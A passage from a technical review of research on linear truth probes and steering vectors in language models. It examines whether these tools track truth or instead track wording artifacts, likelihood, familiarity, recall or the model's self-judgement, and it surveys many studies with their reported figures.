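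With a limit of 0.53, this leaves 476 pairs. The cleaned set is balanced only on these six features, and its mix of topics has changed. It keeps 3 of 16 pairs about nutrition and 6 of 22 about superstitions, but 78 of 100 about general misconceptions.

### Probes fitted on TruthfulQA

To test whether probes pick up the leak, Namjoo and colleagues built 131 new conflict pairs, in which the false answer has the negations, the hedge and the extra length. One false answer reads "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice", followed by a claim that the liver often can't cope alone. They also made 131 pairs with no instructions about wording. They fitted linear probes on the full or the cleaned TruthfulQA and counted how often a probe scored the true answer above the false one, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

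| Probe's input | Reversed wording, full set | Reversed wording, cleaned set | Natural wording, full set | Natural wording, cleaned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B activations | 26.7% | 45.0% | 63.4% | 61.1% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B activations | 42.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini activations | 43.5% | 58.0% | 61.1% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B activations | 58.8% | 63.4% | 66.4% | 63.4% |
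| Six wording features only | 0% | 0% | 59.5% | 67.9% |

The Llama probe preferred the false answer in almost three-quarters of the reversed pairs, so wording contributed more to its scores than truth did. When fitted on a random 476 pairs, it scored 24.2%, so the smaller training set doesn't explain the improvement after cleaning. Even on naturally worded pairs, the probes did little better than the six wording features, which suggests they had learned very little about truth.

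These probes were weak by the standards of the earlier experiments. They were fitted on small models, with the last layer's activations averaged over all tokens, whereas most truth probes use a middle layer and the final token. The reversed false answers are also convoluted, and a model could misread them. Still, a probe fitted on TruthfulQA can clearly learn the benchmark's wording. Li, Patel and colleagues fitted their steering directions on TruthfulQA answers, and Armstrong and colleagues' TruthfulQA direction did much better on that benchmark than their science direction. Some of that advantage could come from a preference for denials.

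High scores on these benchmarks therefore need to be compared with a wording baseline. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000 for linear probes on four sets that include TruthfulQA and HaluEval QA. On HaluEval QA, word counts score almost as high. On TruthfulQA, the probe must use something beyond the six features, although it may use them as well.

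Researchers who check for wording mostly check length. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) gives an AUROC of 0.546 for length alone on TruthfulQA, and concludes that length shortcuts can't explain probe scores that are more than 0.34 higher. But negation is the main wording cue that gives away the true answers in TruthfulQA, and this check would miss it. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses a better design, comparing only answers of similar length. Its probe's AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.881, so length contributed little to the ranking. The same kind of comparison would work for negation. Length needs checking even when models write the answers themselves. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that Mistral's wrong answers tended to be longer than its right ones, and that length alone often matched more sophisticated detectors.

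### Artifacts in steering data

The same artifacts can get into steering vectors, because a difference of means also picks up other properties that differ between the two sets of examples. Namjoo and colleagues cite *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) on this point, but that paper tested deliberate data corruption on six behaviours, such as power-seeking, none of them related to truthfulness. Its results are still useful, and simple arithmetic explains most of them.

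Suppose clean pairs would give the vector d. If a share p of the pairs have their labels swapped, the result is

(1 − p)d − pd = (1 − 2p)d

which is shorter but points the same way. If the share p comes from pairs for another behaviour with vector e, the result is (1 − p)d + pe, which points in a new direction. With d and e equally long and at right angles, the vector turns by 14 degrees at p = 0.2 and 34 degrees at p = 0.4. Anderson and colleagues found much the same pattern. Swapped labels mostly shortened the vector, while pairs from another behaviour turned it and could make steering induce that behaviour too. Up to 10–20% corruption had little effect on the intended behaviour.

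That tolerance doesn't carry over directly to artifacts of wording. In TruthfulQA, 25% of true answers and 6% of false ones open with a negation, but these pairs are correctly labelled. The vector is d + 0.19e, where d is the effect of truth on the activations and e is the effect of a negative opening. If e is several times larger than d, it will dominate. Anderson and colleagues also tried a robust average that gives less weight to outliers. It helped in most cases but was unreliable when the injected behaviour resembled the intended one. It would probably do little about a feature found in a quarter of the true answers, since those answers aren't outliers.

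*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) shows how much an unplanned imbalance in the examples can change a steering vector's direction. When about 90% of the examples for a concept came from one group of topics, the vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the direction for that topic group, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Subtracting the topic component raised the score to 0.583, but this fix requires knowing which correlated feature to subtract.

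A model's own mistakes can also create an artifact when most of them fall on one answer label, as *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes. Suppose a model says "Yes" too readily, so nearly all its wrong answers are "Yes". Subtracting the average of its wrong answers from the average of its right ones then gives a direction that points partly from "Yes" to "No". Steering along this direction would make the model say "No" more often, which would raise its truthfulness score on questions about misconceptions even if it had become no better at telling true from false.

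### Why true sentences are more probable

People write "Paris is in France" far more often than "Paris is in Egypt", so a model trained to predict text learns to give the first a higher probability. If Ravfogel and colleagues are right that models learn to detect truth because it helps them predict what follows, a real truth direction would also affect the probabilities of later words. Some correlation between truth and likelihood is therefore unavoidable in ordinary text.

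Marks and Tegmark correlated each statement's truth with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave it. The correlation was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for Spanish translations. It was −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions, because the model tends to give false negated statements higher probability. For example, its most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is "France". Negated statements can therefore help test whether a direction tracks truth or likelihood.

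They also built likelihood probes to compare with the truth probes. They had LLaMA-13B write 10,000 passages, ended each one with either the most probable or the hundredth most probable next token, and fitted probes to tell the two kinds apart. These probes did well on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on datasets where true statements were less probable. Truth probes fitted on both affirmative and negated statements don't fail in this way, so they aren't simply likelihood probes.

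The control doesn't rule out that likelihood influences the truth probes, because cases where truth and likelihood conflict show only which contributes more. The passages also vary only in how surprising the last token is, but a claim can be implausible as a whole even if none of its words is surprising.

Their steering results are harder to reconcile with a clean separation. They added each direction to a model's activations on false Spanish translations and measured how far its verdict moved towards TRUE, where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model was as confident as with real truths. They then subtracted the direction on true translations and measured the move towards FALSE. For difference-of-means directions in LLaMA-2-13B, the results were:

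| Direction fitted on | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| Cities, affirmative and negated | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The likelihood direction classifies truth badly, yet it changed the model's verdicts at least as much as the direction from number comparisons. Marks and Tegmark call this result surprising and suggest that the 0.95 correlation between truth and likelihood in the Spanish data may explain it. A good way to check would be to repeat the test on negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89. Until then, the fact that a direction can push the model towards TRUE is weak evidence that it represents truth.

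### Rewriting statements in unfamiliar ways

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, approached likelihood from the other side, by keeping the facts and changing the text. They added typos or stray punctuation, changed the word order to resemble that of Yoda in *Star Wars*, or translated the statements into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses their truth. They measured how unfamiliar the result was by its perplexity:

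PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | earlier tokens))

N is the number of tokens and P(uᵢ | earlier tokens) is the probability the model gave to token i. If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is the cube root of 64 (2 × 4 × 8), which is 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. For one model with public training data, perplexity was lower for statements whose phrases were common in that data (a correlation of −0.69).

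Each rewritten dataset had its own newly fitted probes, so a failure to transfer from the original wording can't explain poor results. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, linear probes, non-linear probes and a third method all had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple original statements. The third method asks the model whether the statement is correct and compares the probabilities of the two answers. All three did worse as perplexity rose.

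Haller and colleagues summarize each decline as a slope. For the non-linear probe on this model, the slope was −0.43 on the simple statements, −0.77 on OpenBookQA and −1.76 on the exam questions in MMLU. On the simple statements, slopes ranged from −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B to −1.53 for Llama-3.1-70B. They call the slopes standardized, but a fully standardized slope with one predictor can't go below −1, so the sizes are hard to interpret. On MMLU, the non-linear probe showed no clear decline for either Gemma model, with slopes that were slightly positive and within the margin of error of zero.

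These results may mean that the probes measure familiarity. In that case, true statements resemble the training text more than false ones do, and typos make both unfamiliar, so the probe loses its signal. Haller and colleagues prefer another explanation, that the model's knowledge is itself brittle. If typos stop the model from recognising a fact, it has no belief about whether the statement is true, and even a perfect belief probe would fail.

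The model's own verdicts got worse along with the probes, which fits the second reading. The translation result also fits, since translation lowered the AUROC sharply without raising perplexity. But perplexity may not be comparable across languages, and machine translation can introduce errors that make a label wrong.

The probes had an AUROC of 0.52 on MMLU's college mathematics questions, where perplexity was low (6.5), and 0.91 on the marketing questions, where perplexity was 15.4. The model answered 33% of the mathematics questions correctly and 90% of the marketing ones, so the probes' performance seems to depend on how well the model answers the questions rather than on how familiar the text is overall.

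None of this rules out familiarity, because a familiarity probe would rely on the difference in probability between true and false statements, which average perplexity doesn't measure. The unchanged AUROC under negation doesn't rule it out either, because a probe fitted only on negated statements could learn that the less familiar ones are true. A more decisive test would ask the model about each rewritten statement and run the probe on those it still judges correctly. Any failures there would be due to the probe. Haller and colleagues ran a similar test on questions that the model had answered correctly and found about the same decline, but the model had answered them in their original wording.

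On balance, brittle knowledge seems the better explanation for most of the decline. It is also a problem for anyone using a probe, because the probe's output would change with the wording even if it measured belief perfectly.

### What most people believe

Popular misconceptions can be used to test whether a direction tracks truth or common belief, but negated statements can't. The table gives the score that a direction tracking each property should assign.

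| Statement | Truth | Common belief | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | high | high | high |
| Paris is not in Egypt. | high | high | low |
| The colour red enrages bulls. | low | high | high |
| 3,847 + 2,619 = 6,466 | high | no settled opinion | low |

TruthfulQA is a large collection of cases like the bulls example. One could fit a direction on uncontroversial facts, where truth and common belief agree, and test it on the 476 cleaned pairs. A direction for common belief should score below chance. Fitting the direction on TruthfulQA itself would invalidate the test, because the probe could then learn the dataset's wording.

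Misconceptions are an imperfect way to separate truth from likelihood in a language model. People write about famous ones largely to debunk them, so the training text may contain the correction about as often as the mistake. Sums with large numbers avoid this problem because hardly anyone has written down or held an opinion about 3,847 + 2,619. A probe that transfers from such sums to facts about cities isn't relying on how often people have asserted a statement, but it could still be tracking what people would accept if they checked.

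*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared false statements that people believed in an earlier era with statements that were false by that era's standards. A probe that separated the two groups was nearly at right angles to a truth probe, which suggests that a model represents "people then believed this" separately from truth. The angle alone is weak evidence, for the reasons Ying and colleagues gave, and the result may not apply to beliefs that most people hold today.

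Training a model on new documents can separate truth from what the model has learned. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on documents asserting false facts. Probes fitted on general knowledge then scored the implanted falsehoods more like true statements than false ones. The facts had not changed, so these probes were not measuring truth in the strict sense. They could have been measuring either the model's belief or what its training text asserts, because the new documents changed both.

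## Does the direction read whether the model is recalling a fact?

A model can answer a question about a famous person by recalling what it learned in training, but it has to guess about someone who wasn't in its training data. Recalled answers are right more often than guesses, so a direction that tracked recall would separate many right answers from wrong ones without representing truth.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has stored. Their example is Barack Obama, who was born in Honolulu but whose name often appears alongside Chicago. A model can use that association to answer correctly that Obama taught law in Chicago, or to answer wrongly that he was born there. (Their version has him studying in Chicago, which he didn't.) If the activations reflect only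 the use of the association, they will be similar for both answers. But a model that completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" probably has nothing stored about her, so its activations should be different.

### Sorting errors by how much they depend on the subject

Cheang and colleagues took facts about people from Wikidata, a public database, and turned them into unfinished sentences such as "The name of the father of X is". The facts covered only fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, so the Obama cities example is not from their data. LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B each completed 12,293 sentences. Completions that matched the database counted as correct recall.

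To sort the wrong completions, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's name, so that the model could no longer use it, and measured how far the probabilities for the next token moved. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

P is the set of probabilities before the block, and Q is the set after it. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if P and Q have no token in common. Suppose a model gives "Chicago" 0.9 and "Boston" 0.1 when it can use the name, and 0.5 each when it can't. The divergence is then 0.15.

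An error counts as associated if its divergence is above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recall | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

This cut-off is strict, because an error counts as associated only if it depends on the name more than the average correct answer does. Many correct answers presumably fall below that average, so some of the errors labelled unassociated probably involve a fair amount of recall.

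### Which errors a detector can catch

In LLaMA's early layers, the activations at the prompt's last token were nearly parallel within each class, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. By layer 25, the similarity had dropped to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, as their activations took on information specific to each person. It was still about 0.5 among unassociated errors, which formed a separate cluster. Associated errors overlapped almost completely with correct answers.

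Cheang and colleagues then trained separate detectors for each kind of error, using 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, and tested them on 200 new examples of each. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA:

| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations over the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
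| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views for the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The last row is the most informative, because page views contain no information from inside the model and don't depend on the question, yet they detect unassociated errors almost as well as the activations do. Among the least popular subjects, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. Among the most popular, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. A detector that tracked only a subject's popularity would therefore seem quite good at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

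The same split appeared when the researchers trained models to refuse questions they would get wrong. A LLaMA model trained on unassociated errors refused 82% of new questions that led to such errors, whereas one trained on associated errors refused only 33% of new questions that led to associated errors. The first model also refused 28% of the questions that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so its refusals didn't separate these two groups.

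An AUROC of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72) is still clearly above chance, so something at the last token differs between associated errors and correct answers. These results suggest that the direction mainly, but not only, reads recall. They are much stronger evidence against the direction tracking truth than against it tracking belief, since a belief probe should give the model's sincere mistakes high scores.

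### Is the sorting circular?

Cheang and colleagues define associated errors as those where blocking attention from the subject has a large effect. Their later finding that blocking attention has a large effect on both correct answers and associated errors therefore follows from the definition. They acknowledge this and point to two other interventions. Corrupting the activations at the subject's name or at the last token also changed the output a lot for correct answers and associated errors, but much less for unassociated errors.

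This reply is weaker than it might seem. Information about the subject reaches the last token through attention, so if cutting that path changes the output a lot, damaging the activations at the start of the path probably will too. The procedure may also have sorted errors partly by how confident the model was. The model's probabilities were more concentrated on a few tokens for correct answers and associated errors, and a concentrated distribution usually changes more when disturbed.

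The objection is weaker against the detection results. Choosing errors that depend on the subject as much as correct answers do stops the detectors from using that dependence as a cue, but it wouldn't remove a truth signal if the activations contained one. The detectors were trained on labelled examples of these errors and still reached only 0.69. But the models were small, the last-token probe used only the final layer, and the researchers recorded the activation before the model wrote its answer. A probe on middle-layer activations, recorded after the model finished the sentence, might do better.

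In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) avoid the circularity by setting the strength of the association themselves. They invented 20,000 people, wrote biographies for half of them and trained small models on the text. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute such as birthplace; otherwise the attribute was random. Some detectors of false answers worked well at ρ = 0, but most, including linear probes, did much worse at ρ = 0.9. Training the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well as ρ rose, at every size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters.

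In this experiment, a model's activations couldn't show whether a surname-based guess about an unseen person was right, because the model had never seen that information. The same may be true of some of Cheang and colleagues' associated errors. If a model never learned that a person was born in Honolulu, it can't represent "Chicago" as false. It could do so if it gives the right birthplace when the question is reworded. Separating these two cases would show whether the probes are missing a truth signal or the model has none.

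Wang and colleagues also tested larger models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They measured how strongly a question and the model's answer were associated by taking the Wikipedia articles that mention the things named in either one and computing the share that mention both. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, every detector they tried got worse as this share rose, and in the highest of five groups most were barely better than guessing. This measure doesn't involve attention, so the result supports the conclusion that strong associations make errors hard to detect.

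### How the mix of errors sets the score

A benchmark's mix of errors can make a recall detector look like a truth detector. AUROC compares random pairs of a correct answer and an error, so if a share q of the errors is associated, then

AUROC = q × Aₐ + (1 − q) × Aᵤ

where Aₐ and Aᵤ are the detector's AUROCs on associated and unassociated errors. Suppose a detector reads only recall, so that Aₐ = 0.5, and catches unassociated errors as well as the best LLaMA probe did, so that Aᵤ = 0.93. The table applies it to the error mixes that Cheang and colleagues found and to an imaginary benchmark of popular mistakes, assuming that Aₐ and Aᵤ stay the same throughout.

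| Answers | Share of errors that are associated | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Least popular subjects | 1% | 0.93 |
| All subjects | 16% | 0.86 |
| Most popular subjects | 29% | 0.81 |
| Imaginary benchmark of popular mistakes | 90% | 0.54 |

A detector that can't distinguish recalled truths from recalled falsehoods would score 0.86 on the full dataset, and someone who saw only that score might think the detector was a good truth probe. On the imaginary benchmark, the same detector would seem not to transfer.

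Real benchmarks may well differ in the kinds of error they produce. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) links errors on TruthfulQA to associations that the model retrieves without enough checking. It links errors on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, to poor coordination among the parts of the model that retrieve facts, although retrieval stays active. These descriptions don't correspond exactly to associated and unassociated errors, but they suggest that the kinds of error do vary. A difference like this could explain some of the failed transfer between question sets, including the small gain on TruthfulQA from Armstrong and colleagues' science direction. Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting results for the two kinds of error separately, which would make this explanation easy to check.

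### A signal for familiar names

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) gives direct evidence that models represent whether they recognise a name. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a few active directions out of thousands. In Google's Gemma 2 models, it found one direction that was active for familiar names like "Michael Jordan" and another for unfamiliar names like "Michael Joordan". Both worked across athletes, films, songs and cities. Steering a chat model along the unfamiliar direction made it refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and even a question about a well-known basketball player. Steering along the familiar direction made it invent details about a made-up player.

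A model can recognize a name and still get facts about the person wrong. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) studied four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. At every size, a probe applied to the prompt before the model answered distinguished famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99. Yet of 42 famous athletes, the models, from smallest to largest, described only 0, 2, 10 and 19 correctly in all five attempts. Separating right from wrong answers about these athletes was much harder. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.93, but results varied so much between models and scoring rules that Brzezinka calls this figure suggestive rather than established.

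Steering with a direction that mixes truth with familiarity could be harmful. In Brzezinka (2026), *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, steering Gemma-4-12B towards familiarity cut its refusal rate on unknown entities from 73% to zero, and steering it the other way raised its refusal rate on well-known entities from 24% to 100%. Someone who mistook this direction for truthfulness and steered towards it would get a model that answers even when it has nothing to recall.

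### Statements about things that don't exist

The recall explanation fits probes trained on a model's own answers, as Azizian and colleagues' were, better than it fits probes trained on statements. A model can recall as much about Paris when it reads "Paris is in Egypt" as when it reads "Paris is in France". A direction that separates these statements has to reflect whether the claim matches what the model recalls, not just whether the model recalls something.

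A different problem for probes trained on statements is what they output when the model has nothing to recall. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this with statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They generated the names from letter sequences common in real names, then used databases, word lists and web searches to remove any that already existed. The statements covered cities, medicines and word definitions, and they labelled them "neither" because a model has no basis for calling them true or false. They tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

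The researchers trained three of their probes only on true and false statements. To let these probes abstain, they added conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to convert a score into a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set contained both labels or none, the statement counted as "neither". The probes still confidently classified many of the invented statements as true or false. Training had fixed a direction that separates true from false, but it did not determine where other statements would fall along that direction, and they need not fall in the middle. If the direction tracked only whether the model was recalling a fact, all the invented statements should have fallen at the false end, so the ones classified as true are evidence against that interpretation.

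Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own method trains three probes, which separate true statements from the rest, false ones from the rest and "neither" from the rest. It converts their scores z into probabilities that add up to one:

p(class k) = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z_true) + e^(z_false) + e^(z_neither))

Before this step, it rescales and shifts each score. It also uses every token instead of only the last. It classified statements better than the two-class probes did, both on its training topic and on the other topics. A simpler three-class probe that used only the last token did about as well on its own training topic, so much of the improvement there seems to come from adding the third class. The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, so a low truth score is not the same as a high falsehood score.

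As expected, a probe trained on invented names recognises them better than one that has never seen any. The third direction could be detecting odd strings of letters rather than missing knowledge, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that their invented statements need further validation as stand-ins for what a model doesn't know. Brzezinka's results with Polish models are some evidence against the odd-strings explanation, because the models' activations also separated famous names from real but obscure ones, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 1.00.

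Two follow-up studies used the three-class probe to examine what models believe. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, added familiar fictional claims, such as Bikini Bottom being in the Pacific Ocean. They retrained the probe with either the fictional or the invented statements relabelled as true. On average, fewer than 8% of the real truths that the probe had classified as true were no longer classified that way after retraining. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used the probe to estimate how well each belief holds up alongside other claims that the model doesn't reject. In 83.3% of combinations of model and topic, beliefs estimated to be less stable shifted more than others with similar probe scores when a user repeatedly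 challenged the model. This is some evidence that the probe's readings correspond to something that affects the model's behaviour.

A third class helps with cases like Brenda Johnston's birthplace, but not with Obama's. If a model confidently but wrongly associates Obama's birth with Chicago, a three-class probe would probably classify that claim as true, because it matches what the model recalls. The invented names only cover cases where the model has nothing to recall, so testing the probe on misleading recall would require a set of false claims that the model itself associates with their subjects.

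## Does the direction read confidence or the model's verdict on its own answer?

A model that believes its own mistake will usually say it is correct when asked, just as it does for its correct answers. Its verdicts agree with the answer key much of the time, so a direction that tracked them could be mistaken for a truthfulness direction. A confidence direction could be mistaken for one too, like the imaginary probe that labelled 86% of answers correctly from confidence alone.

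### Four kinds of confidence

Researchers use "confidence" for at least four quantities, which can differ widely for the same answer. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24. It writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 58, and that the answer is 398. The second step is wrong, and the right answer is 408. The values below are invented.

| Kind of confidence | How to measure it | Value for "398" |
|---|---|---|
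| Token probability | Take the probability the model gave the answer's tokens as it wrote them | 0.99 |
| Consistency | Repeat the question and count how often the same answer comes back | 0.4 |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a percentage | 95% |
| Self-judgement | Show the model its answer, ask if it is correct, and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" | 0.2 |

Token probability is high because 340 plus 58 is 398, so the answer follows once the model has written the slip. Consistency is low because the model makes the slip in only four of ten attempts. Stated confidence is often high whatever the answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that Google's Gemma 4 31B rated its confidence at 100 out of 100 for more than 98% of its answers to one set of exam questions. Self-judgement is low here because the model detects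 the slip when it rereads its working.

### Crossing correctness with self-judgement

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, built cases where a model's judgement of its own answer conflicts with whether the answer is correct. Four chat models answered maths problems and questions about which actor played a film character, with eight attempts at each question. Lu kept the questions that got at least one right and one wrong answer, picked one of each at random, and asked the model about each answer, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" An answer counted as endorsed if "Yes" had at least 70% of the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", and as rejected if "Yes" had at most 30%. Lu dropped the pair if either answer fell in between.

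This gives four cells. The counts for two of the models show how differently they judge themselves.

| Cell | Answer | Verdict | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Llama-3.1-8B, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | endorsed | 2,139 | 927 |
| B | correct | rejected | 168 | 1,853 |
| C | wrong | endorsed | 1,719 | 293 |
| D | wrong | rejected | 588 | 2,487 |

The Qwen model endorsed three-quarters of its wrong answers, and the Llama model rejected two-thirds of its right ones. The conflict cases are right answers the model rejected (B) and wrong answers it endorsed (C). A direction for correctness should score B above C, and a direction for self-judgement should do the reverse. Lu recorded the activation at the answer's last token, before the model saw the question about its answer.

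### Three contrasts

Write μ_A for the average activation in cell A, and so on. Lu compares three directions:

W_mix = μ_A − μ_D

W_self = ½[(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)]

W_corr = ½[(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)]

W_self subtracts the mean for rejected answers from the mean for endorsed ones, separately for correct and wrong answers, and averages the two differences. W_corr subtracts the mean for wrong answers from the mean for correct ones, separately for endorsed and rejected answers, and also averages the differences. Adding W_self and W_corr cancels μ_B and μ_C and leaves μ_A − μ_D, which is W_mix. A researcher who fits a direction on cases where correctness and self-judgement agree therefore gets the sum of W_self and W_corr.

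Suppose correctness shifts the activation by 2 along one axis, up for correct answers and down for wrong ones, and self-judgement shifts it by 3 along another. Then W_corr = (4, 0), W_self = (0, 6) and W_mix = (4, 6).

| Cell | Activation | Score along W_mix |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 3) | 26 |
| B | (2, −3) | −10 |
| C | (−2, 3) | 10 |
| D | (−2, −3) | −26 |

The direction separates A from D perfectly but ranks wrong, endorsed answers above correct, rejected ones. If a is the size of the shift from correctness and b the size of the shift from self-judgement, the average score of C minus that of B is

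4(b² − a²)

which here is 4 × (9 − 4) = 20. Self-judgement dominates whenever b is larger than a, whatever the angle between the two shifts. If b were 1, the difference would be 4 × (1 − 4) = −12, and the direction would rank the conflict cases by correctness.

Most studies subtract the average of all wrong answers from the average of all correct ones and never ask for a verdict. That contrast is a different mixture. If the model endorses a share e₁ of its correct answers and a share e₀ of its wrong ones, and the two effects simply add, the result is

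W_corr + (e₁ − e₀) × W_self

For Qwen2.5-7B on maths, e₁ is 0.93 and e₀ is 0.75, so the usual contrast should contain only 0.18 of W_self. In the worked example, that would be too little to put C above B.

### What transferred

Lu fitted the directions on maths and tested them on conflict cases about films, then did the reverse. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the middle and later layers. The last column gives the chance that the usual contrast, fitted without verdicts, ranks a wrong answer the model endorsed above a correct one it rejected.

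| Model | Transfer | W_self predicting the verdict | W_corr predicting correctness | Usual contrast, C above B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | maths to films | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | films to maths | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | maths to films | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | films to maths | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | maths to films | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.72 |
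| Qwen2.5-14B | films to maths | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3-7B | maths to films | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| OLMo-3-7B | films to maths | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

In every row, both the usual contrast and W_corr follow the model's verdict rather than the answer key. Correctness and verdict are exact opposites in these cases, so an AUROC of 0.30 for correctness is an AUROC of 0.70 for the verdict.

The pattern held when Lu applied the same directions to MMLU's exam questions and to the two-option version of TruthfulQA, with the answer letters supplied rather than written by the model. Across the 16 combinations of model, source and target, W_self predicted the verdict with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.82, while W_corr's AUROCs for correctness were 0.21 to 0.49, below the chance level of 0.5.

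W_corr surprisingly follows the verdict, even though its formula balances endorsed and rejected answers. This is probably because self-judgement comes in degrees, while the formula only balances a yes-or-no version of it. Among endorsed answers, the model probably leans further towards "Yes" on the correct ones than on the wrong ones. If so, subtracting the wrong endorsed answers from the correct ones still picks up some self-judgement. This would also explain why the usual contrast follows the verdict so closely when it should contain little of W_self. For OLMo on maths, e₁ − e₀ is only 0.10, yet its contrast has the highest value in the last column.

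Lu's analysis of all four cells supports this reading. It compares answers to the same question and separately estimates how much a direction's score depends on correctness and on the model's verdict. In all eight transfers, W_corr's score depended more on the verdict (coefficients of 0.35 to 0.69) than on correctness (0.10 to 0.23). In six of the eight, W_self's score depended more on correctness than W_corr's did. These results make sense if both contrasts mostly pick up one graded evaluation of the answer, and would be very strange if the contrasts isolated different properties.

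The coefficients for correctness are all above zero, so the scores rise somewhat with correctness when the verdict stays the same. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, also had a correctness direction (W_corr) that worked within a single domain. Its AUROC for predicting correctness was 0.69 on held-out maths conflicts but 0.22 on films. The model may have a signal for correct arithmetic that is separate from its verdict, but if so, the signal did not carry over to recalling actors.

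### Controls and limits

Token probability doesn't explain the result. Lu removed the part of each score predictable from the answer's average token probability and length, and W_self still had a higher AUROC than W_corr in all eight transfers between maths and films. In each transfer, the gap was also larger than for directions fitted on shuffled labels and for random directions.

A tendency to say "Yes" could also look like self-judgement. To control for this, Lu had the models reply with X or Y on MMLU and TruthfulQA, and averaged over two prompts that swapped the letters' meanings. W_self kept its advantage in all 16 comparisons, though in four the uncertainty range included zero because the models had rejected only 4 or 13 correct answers. This control covers only the test data, since the directions still came from the Yes-or-No question. With the original verdicts, one of the 16 comparisons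 failed when Lu controlled for the answer's letter and probability.

The conflict cases come only from questions that the model answered both correctly and incorrectly within eight attempts, so on many of them it may have no belief in Ren and colleagues' sense. Lu's result may therefore not apply to a misconception that a model repeats every time. Lu tested only models with at most 14 billion parameters and did no steering. The directions were differences of means, and a trained classifier might separate correctness from self-judgement better.

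Ranking C above B counts against the claim that a direction tracks truth, but not against the claim that it tracks the model's beliefs. The same is true of giving a confident mistake a high score.

The selection also leaves open how common the conflicts are in ordinary use. A rough estimate is possible from Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, who had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and then check its own answers. It got 75.5% right, and it endorsed 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, that makes:

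| | Endorsed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 740 | 15 |
| Wrong | 167 | 78 |

About 18% of answers are conflict cases, and nearly all of those are wrong answers that the model endorses. A probe that read only the yes-or-no verdict would label 82% of the answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.65.

### The verdict is in the activations early

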